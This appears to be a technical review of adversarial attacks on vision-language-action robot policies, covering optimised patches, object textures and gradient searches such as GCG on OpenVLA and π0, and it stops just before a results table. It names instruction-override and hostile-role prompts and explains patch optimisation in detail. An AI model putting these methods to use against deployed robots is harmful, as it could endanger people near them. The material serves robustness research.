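# Template-based and optimisation-based attacks on vision-language-action robot policies

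## Robot policies, the two kinds of attack, and how success is measured

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. Researchers usually make one by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recorded demonstrations of robots at work. Since 2024, several groups have studied how to deliberately make these policies fail. Template-based attacks use an input with a fixed pattern, such as a stock phrase added to the instruction, grain over the camera image, or a direct order to do something else. In an optimisation-based attack, a computer chooses the input by trying changes on a model, measuring how each one affects the robot's actions, and keeping what works. Optimisation takes more effort and usually more access to the model. It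 is hard to say how much more harm it does, because published studies use different rules for what an attacker may change and different definitions of success.

### From an image and a sentence to a movement

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, write a VLA policy as a conditional probability distribution:

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l)

Here aₜ is the action at time step t, the o's are the observations so far (camera images and, in some systems, the positions of the robot's joints), and l is the instruction. The network's visual encoder turns image patches into lists of numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into motor commands.

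The policy controls the robot in a loop. The camera takes a picture, the network computes an action from the picture and the instruction, the arm moves, and the next picture shows the result. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. OpenVLA, the policy that most attack papers use, keeps no memory between steps. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes its input at each step as a single image and the instruction. The control program therefore has to supply the same instruction at every step, because nothing else in the input identifies the task.

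OpenVLA makes about six decisions a second, or about 180 in a 30-second task, so an attacker who adds a few words to the instruction influences all of them with one edit. A change to the image lasts only if the attacker alters every frame or leaves a physical object in the scene. Mistakes can also compound, because an arm pushed off course produces images unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes the next action worse. Li and colleagues list this compounding as one of the differences between VLA safety and chatbot safety. But the next image also shows the mistake, and a decent policy may correct it, so one wrong action need not spoil the task.

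### Three ways of writing down a movement

The policies under attack, the victims, differ most in the action decoder.

OpenVLA outputs seven numbers per step: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced the model, describes an action tokeniser that converts these numbers into symbols the language model can predict. For each number, the designers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, then replaced the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary with labels for the bins. The network predicts each movement as a string of seven symbols, just as it would predict words. A later version, which *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous numbers instead, so a result on OpenVLA may not hold for OpenVLA-OFT.

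Binning works badly for fast, dexterous control because consecutive actions are almost identical, so a network can score well in training by copying the last symbol. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz et al., 2025) replaces binning with compression. Its tokeniser takes a chunk of future actions and applies a discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, to each dimension of the movement. It then rounds the coefficients, most of which become zero, and merges common combinations into single symbols. Fifty steps of a seven-number action would need 350 symbols under binning, and FAST needs far fewer. A FAST symbol may describe part of the shape of the whole movement, whereas an OpenVLA symbol gives one coordinate at one instant. The π0-FAST policy uses this scheme.

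The original π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) generates actions by flow matching, without action symbols. The policy starts from an array of random numbers the size of a fifty-step chunk of movement, and the "action expert", a smaller network attached to the main one, computes the direction in which to shift them. Ten such shifts turn the noise into a movement. The starting noise is different each time, so the same image and instruction can lead to different movements. Two rollouts from an identical scene may therefore end differently, which matters when counting successes. Flow-based policies remained the reference point in late 2026, when *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposed starting from the robot's recent actions instead of random noise.

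Its successor π0.5 learns first from FAST symbols and then adds an action expert. *π0.5* (2025) describes how the model turns an overall prompt such as "put away the dishes" into a subtask such as "pick up the plate". The action expert works from the subtask and the observations, so a doctored instruction can affect the arm only through the subtask it produces.

### One test for two families

What separates the families is whether anyone used a model's response to choose the input. Write x for the clean input, image and instruction together, and f for the policy. A template-based attack feeds the policy

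x′ = T(x)

where the attacker fixes the function T beforehand: "append this phrase", say, or "add noise of this strength to every pixel". T may involve chance. Fresh random noise on each frame is still a template, because the draw does not depend on what the robot does. An optimisation-based attack feeds the policy x + δ, where δ is the change that achieves

max J(f(x + δ)) over all δ in Δ

Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as changing each pixel's value by at most ε or changing only the pixels inside a small patch. For text, the plus sign means an edit. J measures the harm. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines an untargeted attack, for vision-language models in general, as one that moves the output away from the correct one, so J grows with that distance. In a targeted attack, J grows as the output approaches one the attacker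 chose. Gradient-based methods use the model's derivatives to decide what to change, while search-based methods try candidates and keep the best.

Studies also classify attackers by what they can inspect. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and a black-box attacker as one who sees only its outputs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) places a grey-box attacker between the two, who might know the architecture but not the parameters. According to Dai and colleagues, black-box attackers work in two ways. Some send inputs to the victim and adjust them based on its outputs. Others build the attack on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the victim, and rely on transfer, meaning that an attack also works on something it was not built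 on.

The literature tends to conflate an attack's family (template-based or optimisation-based) with the access it requires. Yan and colleagues classify stock phrases and camera noise as "black-box", a label that would equally fit a search that queries the model ten thousand times. A template requires less than black-box access because it can be written without any output from the victim model. A patch optimised on a surrogate and then printed doesn't need the victim's output either, but it still counts as an optimised attack because a model's responses shaped it. These labels also leave out whether the attacker can alter the robot's input, which matters because an attacker who knows nothing about the weights but can rewrite every camera frame has a great deal of power over the robot.

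The test separates the two kinds of attack clearly at the extremes, but some attacks fall in between. If a study tries six kinds of noise and reports the most damaging, each kind is a template, but choosing the worst after seeing the results is a small search. Attacks that keep a fixed form, such as a change of lighting, and let an algorithm tune its settings are closer to the optimisation end. One method of Yan and colleagues uses gradients to find the most sensitive word in an instruction, then draws replacements partly from word lists that people wrote in advance (a vague pronoun for a noun, one colour for another). *SABER* (2026) trains an attacker to edit instructions. Phrases borrowed from attacks on chatbots are harder to place, since somebody presumably kept them because they worked on a chatbot. They still belong near the template end because that selection was informal and didn't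 involve a robot policy.

Getting a chatbot-style robot planner to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse is a different problem. Dai and colleagues call this jailbreaking and distinguish it from attacks that cause wrong outputs.

### A linear example

A model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results is the simplest case that shows why measuring a model's response helps an attacker so much. Suppose three pixels have weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. A template that brightens all three by 0.1 shifts the output by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.04, because the negative weight cancels part of the effect. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights darkens the second pixel instead and shifts the output by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.08, the most the limit permits.

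A factor of two is modest, but the factor grows with the number of inputs. Suppose there are n weights, all of size m, and each input can change by at most ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the aligned change shifts the output by εmn, because every term has the same sign. If the signs of the change are random, most terms cancel and the typical shift is about εm√n, which is smaller by a factor of √n. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the size OpenVLA takes, n is 150,528 and √n is about 388. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a similar result for linear classifiers when the limit applies to the overall size of the change. Up to a constant factor, they tolerate √n times more random noise than worst-case noise.

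*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) studies a mixed, "semi-random" attack, in which the available directions are random but the attacker optimises among them. For a linear model with a limit on the overall size of the change, optimising over k random directions achieves roughly √(k/n) of the effect of optimising over all n. By this estimate, a template with a few tunable settings has somewhat more effect than a single random direction, but far less than freely optimising every pixel.

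An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows how poorly random noise covers the directions that cause misclassification. They attacked an image classifier by moving each pixel a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training a classifier on images with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, with an error of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the type of noise. Training on the gradient-sign images reduced the error to 17.9%.

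The number 388 should not be applied to robots, though, because it comes from comparing an aligned change with a random one, and templates are rarely random. If all the weights were positive, for example, plain brightening would be the best possible attack. People choose templates using what they know about cameras or language, and that knowledge can replace some of the measurements an optimiser would have to make.

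Real networks are also not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are significantly less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, so a linear prediction is less reliable in the direction the attack uses. The linear model can also underestimate the effect of random noise. It implies that an aligned change of one brightness level in 255 outweighs random noise across the full range, since 388 is more than 255, but Yan and colleagues report that OpenVLA failed in most rollouts under some kinds of ordinary image noise. This is probably because heavy noise spoils the visual features and takes the image far from the training data, an effect that a weighted sum does not capture.

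The example also omits two things that are specific to attacks on these robot policies. First, text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, and a gradient with respect to text only suggests which replacement to try. Second, the example has a single output, whereas a robot acts over a sequence of steps, called a rollout. A shift too small to move the most probable token into another bin may not change the robot's action, while the policy may correct for a larger shift at the next step.

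### Why an optimiser can still come second

Let J now be what the attacker wants to maximise, such as the probability that a rollout fails. If a template's result is in the set of inputs the optimiser may choose from, the best input in that set does at least as much harm as the template, because the template's result is one of the candidates. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses similar logic to check experiments. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, and if it does worse, the multi-step attack is probably faulty.

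Published comparisons nevertheless contain templates that beat optimised attacks, and the argument says where to look for the cause.

Optimisation-based attacks tend to maximise a substitute objective instead of task failure itself, because failure over a whole rollout is slow to measure and derivatives usually can't be computed through the simulator's physics. The substitute can be computed from one image, such as the distance between the robot's normal action and its action under attack. This distance is an imperfect measure of harm, since the robot may correct a large deviation but lose the object after a small one during grasping.

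The two attacks may also face different constraints, in which case the template was never among the candidates the optimiser searched. The word-swapping attack of Yan and colleagues can only replace a word with another of the same part of speech, while a template in the same study is allowed to append a run of meaningless code. If the code does more damage, the result reflects the difference in constraints as much as the optimisation. The same problem arises when image noise that heavily alters every pixel is compared with an attack that must stay invisible.

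The last cause is an incomplete search, or a noisy measurement of what it found. No optimiser tries every image or sentence, and gradient methods can stop at a mediocre local peak. An attacker can guard against the worst of this by starting the search from the template, so that the best candidate so far begins at the template's level. Noise is harder to remove. With 50 rollouts and a true failure rate of 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 8 points. Selecting the candidate with the highest noisy score also tends to overestimate its failure rate. If 32 candidates each make the robot fail half the time and each is tested in five rollouts, there is about a 64% chance that at least one scores five failures out of five. Only fresh rollouts will show that this candidate's true failure rate is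 50% rather than 100%.

### LIBERO and the attack success rate

Most of the experiments take place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks that *LIBERO* (2023) introduced for research on robots that keep learning new skills. Attack studies mostly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks and fifty human demonstrations per task. The clean success rate is the share of rollouts that a policy completes with no attack. *OpenVLA* reports it for versions of the model with separate fine-tuning for each suite, from 1,500 rollouts per figure:

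| Suite | What varies between tasks | Clean success rate | Failures with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | the layout, with the same objects | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Object | the objects, with the same layout | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| Goal | the goal, with the same objects and layout | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| Long (also called 10) | objects, layouts and goals, over longer tasks | 53.7% | 46.3% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of rollouts in which the attacker achieves their goal, and papers define that goal differently. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on several policies, uses three versions. The untargeted rate is one minus the task success rate. The static rate is the share of rollouts in which the arm stays still throughout. The targeted rate is the share in which the robot carries out the action sequence the attacker specified. Yan and colleagues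 report the untargeted rate as a "failure rate".

The untargeted rate counts every failure, including those that would have happened without the attack. If OpenVLA completes 20% of its rollouts on the Long suite under attack, the ASR is 80%. But OpenVLA fails 46.3% of those rollouts without any attack, so the attack accounts for only 33.7 percentage points. It caused about 63% of the rollouts that would otherwise have succeeded to fail (33.7 out of 53.7). On the Object suite, the same ASR would mean a loss of 68.4 points, or 77% of the rollouts that would have succeeded. Li, Zhao and their co-authors acknowledge that failures in their own benchmark may come from the attack or from the limits of the model.

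Subtracting the clean failures is a simple correction, provided that the clean rate comes from the same model, tasks and time limit. It gives only the net effect, so any failures the attack prevents will offset some of those it causes. *SABER* notes that an altered instruction occasionally leads a policy to a safer or more efficient plan, which could make a rollout succeed when it would otherwise have failed. Static rates also need a baseline, because the OpenVLA developers found that policies trained on demonstrations with idle steps sometimes froze permanently without an attack. A targeted rate is least affected by this problem, since a robot will rarely carry out an attacker's chosen sequence by accident unless that sequence resembles one of its ordinary tasks.

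## Patches optimised with the policy's own gradients

Most patch attacks on VLA policies build on *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024; published at ICCV 2025), which studies OpenVLA. The attacker uses the model's weights and some recorded robot footage to compute a small coloured square, which anyone can then place in the camera's view and leave there. The square doesn't change once the robot is moving, so the same one has to work on every frame and every task.

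### Getting a gradient out of 256 bins

A small change to a pixel usually leaves OpenVLA's winning bin the same for each of the seven numbers in an action, so the derivative of the executed movement is zero almost everywhere and gives an optimiser nothing to follow. The probabilities behind the choice do change smoothly, though. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the winning bin with a "soft action", the average of all the bin positions weighted by their probabilities:

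y_soft = Σ_b p_b(x + δ) · b/256

Here x + δ is the camera frame with the patch pasted in, and p_b is the probability the model gives to bin b.

Suppose there were only four bins, at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The robot executes 0.5, and the soft action is 0.55. If a change to the patch moves 0.1 of probability from the second bin to the fourth, the robot still executes 0.5, but the soft action rises to 0.6. The optimiser can build on that rise long before the executed action changes.

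The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes the soft action towards whichever end of the range is further from the correct value. Calling that end y_far, the patch minimises

L_UADA = E[ Σ_i (y_soft,i − y_far,i)² ]

where i runs over the attacked components of the action and E is the average over recorded frames. In the four-bin example the correct value is 0.5, the far end is 1, and the loss falls from 0.2025 to 0.16. The designers aimed for the far end because neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an error of one bin barely moves the arm. An ordinary attack on a classifier lowers the probability of the correct answer without regard to where the probability goes. The study includes such an attack as a baseline, under the name UMA.

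The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) treats the three position components as a direction in space. With p for the correct movement and p̂ for the movement under attack, it minimises

L_UPA = E[ α · (p̂ · p)/(‖p̂‖‖p‖) + β/‖p̂ − p‖ ]

The first term is the cosine of the angle between the two movements, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. The second term shrinks as the gap between them grows. A low loss therefore means the hand moves far in the wrong direction. The researchers set α to 0.8 and β to 0.2 after a grid search.

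In the targeted manipulation attack (TMA), the attacker picks a bin t for each attacked component and raises its probability by minimising the cross-entropy:

L_TMA = E[ −Σ_i log p_t,i(x + δ) ]

This loss uses the probabilities directly, so it needs no soft action. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the same kind of loss for its white-box patches. In the main TMA experiments the target was zero, meaning no movement along the chosen axis.

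### The training loop

The patch starts as random colours. Training runs for 2,000 rounds, each making 50 updates on six recorded frames, for 100,000 updates in all. For every update, the program shears and rotates the patch by random amounts, pastes it into the frames, runs OpenVLA and computes the loss. It then backpropagates the gradients to the patch's pixels and adjusts them, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The random distortions are meant to make the patch work from different viewing angles. Some later versions also vary its position. *ExecGap* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), for example, picks a random location for the patch during training.

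According to the supplement to the 2024 study, the patch covers 5% of the image, about 50 × 50 pixels at OpenVLA's resolution. For testing, the researchers fixed its position in each suite so that it hid neither the robot nor the objects.

All the training frames come from robots that were not under attack, so once the patch causes a first wrong move, the robot sees images that the optimiser never used. The attack still works, probably because the patch stays in view and keeps altering the robot's actions. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), an attack on camera-driven robot policies, addresses this mismatch by running short rollouts during optimisation, so that the training views reflect the attack's effect on the robot.

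### What the patches did in simulation

Wang and colleagues built one set of patches on recordings from the Long suite, using the OpenVLA model fine-tuned for that suite, and ran 500 rollouts per suite. Each suite has its own fine-tuned model, so the results on Spatial, Object and Goal show how well the patches transfer to other models. The table gives failure rates. The optimised attacks in it target the three position components.

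| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.8% | 14.8% | 21.0% | 48.4% | 28.3% |
| UMA (baseline) | 100% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 96.2% | 77.8% | 88.0% | 96.8% | 89.7% |
| TMA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The random-noise patch, an unoptimised baseline, added 4.8 points to the average failure rate, whereas UADA added 76.5.

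The objectives designed for robots contributed little to the failure rate. UMA, the method borrowed from image classification, already reached 99.5%, and UPA had a lower rate. UADA produced larger errors in individual actions, averaging 17.9% of the largest possible error against 11.4% for UMA, but the failure rate hardly separates the two because UMA's is already close to 100%.

The attacks' results differed more in a harder test. The team built new patches with the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots, and tried them on the LIBERO models. UADA still caused failure in every rollout. UPA's failure rate averaged 70.7% and TMA's 86.6%, while UMA's was only 56.4% on the Object suite. Aiming for the far end of the range seems to help mainly when the patch has to transfer.

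Two other groups reproduced the basic result. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured average failure rates of about 97% for both UADA and UPA. Tang and colleagues found that OpenVLA completed at most 1.2% of rollouts on any suite under TMA or UMA. Their own patch, which steers the arm towards directions in which its joints and motors can barely move it, reduced success to 0% on all four suites, but the older attacks had left almost no room for improvement. Even without an attack, however, their OpenVLA completed only 50.2% of Goal rollouts, compared with the 79.2% its developers reported.

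The random patch's effect varies much more between studies. Xu and colleagues also used Gaussian noise on a 50 × 50 square, but their random patch raised the average failure rate from 25.3% to 46.7%, more than four times the increase that Wang and colleagues found. Placement may explain the difference, since Xu's team acknowledges that its patches sometimes cover important objects. An optimised patch in the same position would cover the same objects, so a fair baseline needs a random patch there too.

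### Failures, and a test on a real arm

TMA did not make every task fail. When the attacker set the hand's rotation about one axis to zero, the average failure rate was 67.6%, and only 37.4% on the Object suite. The supplement includes an example of a robot picking up a bowl despite this attack, with the explanation that the task never needed that rotation. Yet the same patch caused a 94% failure rate on the Spatial suite, where the robot also picks up bowls. Presumably it also disturbed other parts of the action, which would make the attack less precise than the word "targeted" suggests.

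The headline scores for TMA don't show whether the patch controls the robot's actions, because they count any failure as a success for the attacker. The supplement reports how closely the actions matched some non-zero targets. For targets of ±0.5 and ±1 along the first position axis, the average error in the simulation setting was between 0.05 and 0.13, so the patch controlled that component fairly well. These patches caused failure rates of 74% to 88%, lower than the 99.5% from holding the same axis still.

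The patches transferred poorly to a different kind of policy. On LLaRA, another VLA model, they raised the failure rate by at most 15.3 points, from 11.9% to 27.2%. The supplement includes no random-patch result for LLaRA.

Wang and colleagues tested the patch physically on a UR10e arm with one fixed webcam, running 100 trials of tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. With the UADA patch, 43% of the trials failed. The team only used tasks the policy had completed without the patch, so the clean failure rate is nominally zero. But the robot might still fail a second clean attempt, so some of the 43% could be ordinary failures. The study reports no trials with a printed random patch.

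### Why the patches look like robot arms

Many of the optimised patches resemble the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA relies on the arm's appearance because it learned from a narrow range of robots and camera positions. Xu and colleagues propose that the visual encoder overfits to the arm, which appears in nearly every training image. Their evidence is stronger because their attack produces arm-like shapes without using the robot's actions. It only pushes the encoder's output away from its normal value. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) deliberately exploits this idea with a patch built on a surrogate that draws the model's attention away from the real arm.

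If this is right, a patch works partly by making the policy misestimate where the robot's hand is. That would also explain why random noise has so little effect, since noise doesn't look like an arm.

### An attacker who sees only the opening frames

The 2024 attack uses complete recordings. Xiaofei Wang, Mingliang Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, give the attacker only the first 10 to 40 frames of a rollout, which in LIBERO can last from 220 to 520 steps, depending on the suite. The attacker then has to use one fixed patch for the rest of the rollout.

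Their method first places the patch by finding where the model's attention to the last frame the attacker saw is strongest for any word of the instruction, and picking the best 42 × 42 pixel window. It then optimises the patch's colours using a loss with two terms. The first rewards moving the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from its normal position. The second makes the robot's movement less smooth. The program extends the hand's path in 100 random directions, finds the one that would bend the path most sharply, and pushes the policy's actions that way.

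With K = 30, this patch reached attack success rates of 73.8% on Spatial, 90.7% on Object, 72.8% on Goal and 86.6% on Long, over 1,000 rollouts per suite. UADA averaged about 59% under the same restriction. This gap overstates UADA's weakness because the comparison gave every method the same number of iterations. The new attack used 50, whereas the original UADA made 100,000 updates.

The paper defines the attack success rate as one minus the task success rate, which should include ordinary failures. Yet it reports 12.0% for UADA on the Long suite at K = 10, although OpenVLA normally fails close to half of those rollouts without a patch. Perhaps the researchers counted only rollouts that succeeded without the attack. Their second measure also suggests this, because it gives partial credit for slowing the robot down and so needs a completion time without the attack. If they did, these rates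 aren't comparable with the failure rates in the table above.

Ten frames were often too few for the attack, and its success rate on the Spatial tasks fell to 33.4%. These tasks were generally harder to disrupt because their short, constrained movements let the robot correct small deviations. Using more opening frames did not always help, because it left less of the rollout to attack.

The physical results are better documented than those from 2024. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues mounted an 18 × 18 cm printed patch facing the camera and ran 50 trials per condition. With the patch, success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. These drops are far too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues reported no test of a same-size board with a random print.

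### Painting the object

A flat patch looks different from every angle, and someone may notice it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, recolour an object that the robot has to handle. The difficulty is that MuJoCo, the simulator behind LIBERO, can't compute how a change to an object's surface affects the image. The researchers therefore draw the object in a second program that can, and paste the result into MuJoCo's picture:

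image = m × object(T) + (1 − m) × background

T is the object's texture, and the mask m is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The second program copies the camera position, the object's pose and the lighting from MuJoCo at each step. The derivative of the robot's action with respect to the texture can then be calculated through the policy and the image. Drawing unmodified objects this way changed OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the substitution itself has little effect on performance.

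*Tex3D* gives more weight to frames where the encoded image is changing quickly. In one example, the weight rises from 0.20 at the start to 0.90 at the grasp. Weighting all frames equally reduced OpenVLA's average failure rate from 88.1% to 82.1%. The method also assigns colours to the corners of the object's 3D mesh and blends between them, which keeps the texture smooth and helps it transfer.

The main tests used 50 trials per task. These are average failure rates over the four suites:

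| Policy | Normal object | Random-noise texture | Optimised, untargeted | Optimised, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

The often-quoted maximum of 96.7% is for targeted textures against OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. Like the TMA scores, it counts all failures, whether or not the robot followed the attacker's path. The controls are better than in most of this literature. Noise textures added between 2 and 7 points to the failure rate, and painting the objects plain green, red, yellow or blue added less than 9 points on any suite, so nearly all of the damage comes from the optimisation.

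Chen and colleagues also compared their textures with flat patches of the 2024 type. In a fixed simulated scene, the patches were the stronger attack, causing a 100% failure rate. That rate fell to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when objects were rotated, while the rate for the textures stayed above 80%. With 3D-printed objects and a real Franka Panda arm, the textures caused a failure rate of about 67%, compared with 41% to 51% for the flat patches.

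### Policies that have no bins

The soft action does not work against π0, which produces its movements by gradually shifting random numbers. For such continuous actions, an attacker can maximise the distance between the clean and attacked outputs, as Yan and colleagues do with their patches. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) found it more effective to maximise the squared difference between the directions of π0's first shift with and without the patch. The remaining nine shifts carry the error forward.

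Tae and Lee's patch is a sticker over the gripper that covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image. Training it on more of the shifts made the attack weaker. On π0, a patch trained on the first shift alone had an average attack success rate of 99.8%, compared with 77.5% for one trained on the first three. Tae and Lee found that the gradients for early and late shifts point in conflicting directions, so adding them cancels part of the signal.

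Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attacked π0 and another policy, RDT, assuming that such models' gradients could not be obtained. They optimised the surface of a ball with a 3 cm radius, intending it to work across tasks and on both policies. To estimate the gradient, they nudged every colour value up or down at random, ran the task, then ran it again with all the nudges reversed. The difference in loss between the two runs showed which change to favour. The estimate was noisy because it used only two measurements to adjust 49,152 values. The optimisation took about a week on one processor.

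The ball cut π0's average success over the paper's 13 tasks from about 77% to 37% on a tidy table, and from 36% to 2% in cluttered scenes. RDT's average fell from about 60% to 27% on a tidy table, and from 33% to 2% in cluttered scenes. On a real two-armed robot, π0's average success over five tasks fell from 60.2% to 28.4%.

The team reports no test with a plain ball, which might itself lower success by distracting the policy or getting in the way. In its other experiments, a ball optimised only to make the arm shake reduced success by 8 to 12 points, so the mere presence of a ball probably accounts for roughly that much at most.

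### What each attacker needs

| Attack | Access to the model | Recordings and other information | Object in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| UADA, UPA and TMA (Wang and colleagues) | weights and gradients | recorded frames with the correct actions | printed patch |
| Execution patch (Tang and colleagues) | weights and gradients | 100 expert recordings per suite, the robot's joint states, mechanics and motor limits | printed patch |
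| Opening-frames patch (Xiaofei Wang and colleagues) | gradients and attention maps | the first 10 to 40 frames, with actions and hand positions | printed patch |
| Object texture (Chen and colleagues) | weights and gradients | a 3D model of the object, camera position, lighting and sample rollouts | recoloured object |
| Gripper sticker (Tae and Lee) | weights and gradients | a pool of wrist-camera images | sticker on the gripper |
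| Textured ball (Yang and colleagues) | outputs only | a simulator that can run the tasks repeatedly and report success | printed ball |

An attacker needs model weights to optimise a patch, but not always the target's own. OpenVLA's weights are public, and the UADA patch optimised on the original model with real-world footage defeated all four fine-tuned LIBERO versions without using their weights. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights secret may therefore still be exposed. The small effect on LLaRA suggests that a model from a different family is safer, although object textures optimised on OpenVLA still made π0 fail in 35% to 44% of rollouts, depending on the suite.

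## VLA-Fool: fixed and optimised attacks on the same robot policy

The patch studies used random patches only as controls for the optimised ones. Yan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of fixed and optimised attacks, because they tested several of each on one policy, an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on LIBERO. Their attack suite, VLA-Fool, changes the instruction, the camera image or both. They ran too few rollouts to establish that a string of meaningless code typed after the instruction does more damage than the best-known gradient-based attack on text, although their results suggest it.

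### How GCG chooses words

The gradient-based method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to make chatbots answer harmful requests. The attacker adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a prompt and adjusts them to lower a loss L. For a chatbot, L is the negative log of the probability that the reply begins with a phrase the attacker chose.

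Trying every replacement for every token would take too long. With 20 adjustable tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, a single change would require about 640,000 runs of the model. GCG uses gradients to shorten the list. A token enters the network as a row of numbers, one for each entry in the vocabulary, with a one for the token present and zeros elsewhere. L therefore has a derivative for every entry, including tokens that aren't in the prompt. If g_v is the derivative for token v, replacing the current token c with v changes the loss by roughly

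g_v − g_c

Each round of GCG has five steps:

1. Compute these derivatives at every position the attacker may change.
2. At each position, keep the k tokens with the most negative derivatives.
3. Draw B swaps at random from all these lists, each replacing one token.
4. Run the model on the B altered prompts and measure the actual loss of each.
5. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

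Setting k = 256 reduces the 640,000 swaps in the example to 5,120, of which the program might test 512. It has to test them because a derivative is only reliable for small changes, and replacing a word is a large change.

An older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues found that this difference greatly affects the success rate. GCG made a chatbot produce the exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

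An attacker who only wants a robot to fail doesn't need a target phrase. VLA-Fool's version of GCG pushes the robot's action away from the normal one, so it keeps the token swap with the highest loss instead of the lowest. Yan and colleagues don't report how many tokens the search could change or how many rounds it ran, so it's hard to judge how thorough it was.

### A search through hand-written word lists

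GCG usually produces gibberish. The team's own method, semantically greedy coordinate gradient (SGCG), tries to keep the instruction readable. It runs four separate searches, each limited to one class of wording change:

| Variant | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SGCG 1, vague reference | replaces a named object with a pronoun or general noun | "the object" for "the bowl" |
| SGCG 2, altered attribute | changes or removes a colour, size or material | "blue" for "red" |
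| SGCG 3, blurred scope | loosens a location or quantity | "near" for "between" |
| SGCG 4, negation or comparison | adds a negative or alters a comparison | "second smallest" for "smallest" |

SGCG first computes the gradient of the loss at each word's position and selects the position i* where the gradient is largest:

i* = argmax_i ‖∇_{e_i} L‖

Here e_i is the list of numbers that represents word i inside the model. The program combines two sets of candidates for that position. One contains words with similar internal representations, along with suggestions from a language model that fills in blanks. The other is a list for the variant's class, such as pronouns for SGCG 1 or colours and sizes for SGCG 2. The program tries the candidates, keeps the one that most increases the loss, and repeats.

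The hand-written lists make SGCG partly template-based. VLA-Fool has no control experiment that applies the same lists at random positions, so its results don't show how much the gradients contribute.

A replacement must also be the same part of speech as the original word. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent SGCG from replacing a noun with a pronoun, one of SGCG 1's main edits, or from inserting "not" where the instruction has no adverb. But one of the paper's examples replaces "the black bowl" with "the one", so the program presumably applied the rule loosely.

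### The fixed attacks

VLA-Fool's three fixed text attacks come from earlier work on chatbots. The context override follows the instruction with a directive to disregard it and do something else. The random-code attack adds a meaningless string that looks like a code fragment. The misleading prefix gives the robot a hostile role and a destructive goal.

The image attacks use six kinds of noise:

- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and small amounts are the most common.
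- Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white.
- Speckle noise scales each pixel by a random factor, so bright areas change most.
- Uniform noise adds a random amount from a fixed range, with every amount equally likely.
- The PRNG attack adds a pattern from a pseudo-random number generator.
- The DP attack randomises the image in the style of differential privacy, a technique for hiding individual records in a dataset.

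VLA-Fool also includes two patches optimised with the model's gradients. One imitates a small object in the scene, and the other sits on the robot's arm. Both maximise the squared distance between the normal action and the action under attack.

### The results

The table gives failure rates as the paper reports them, rounded to one decimal place for the individual suites:

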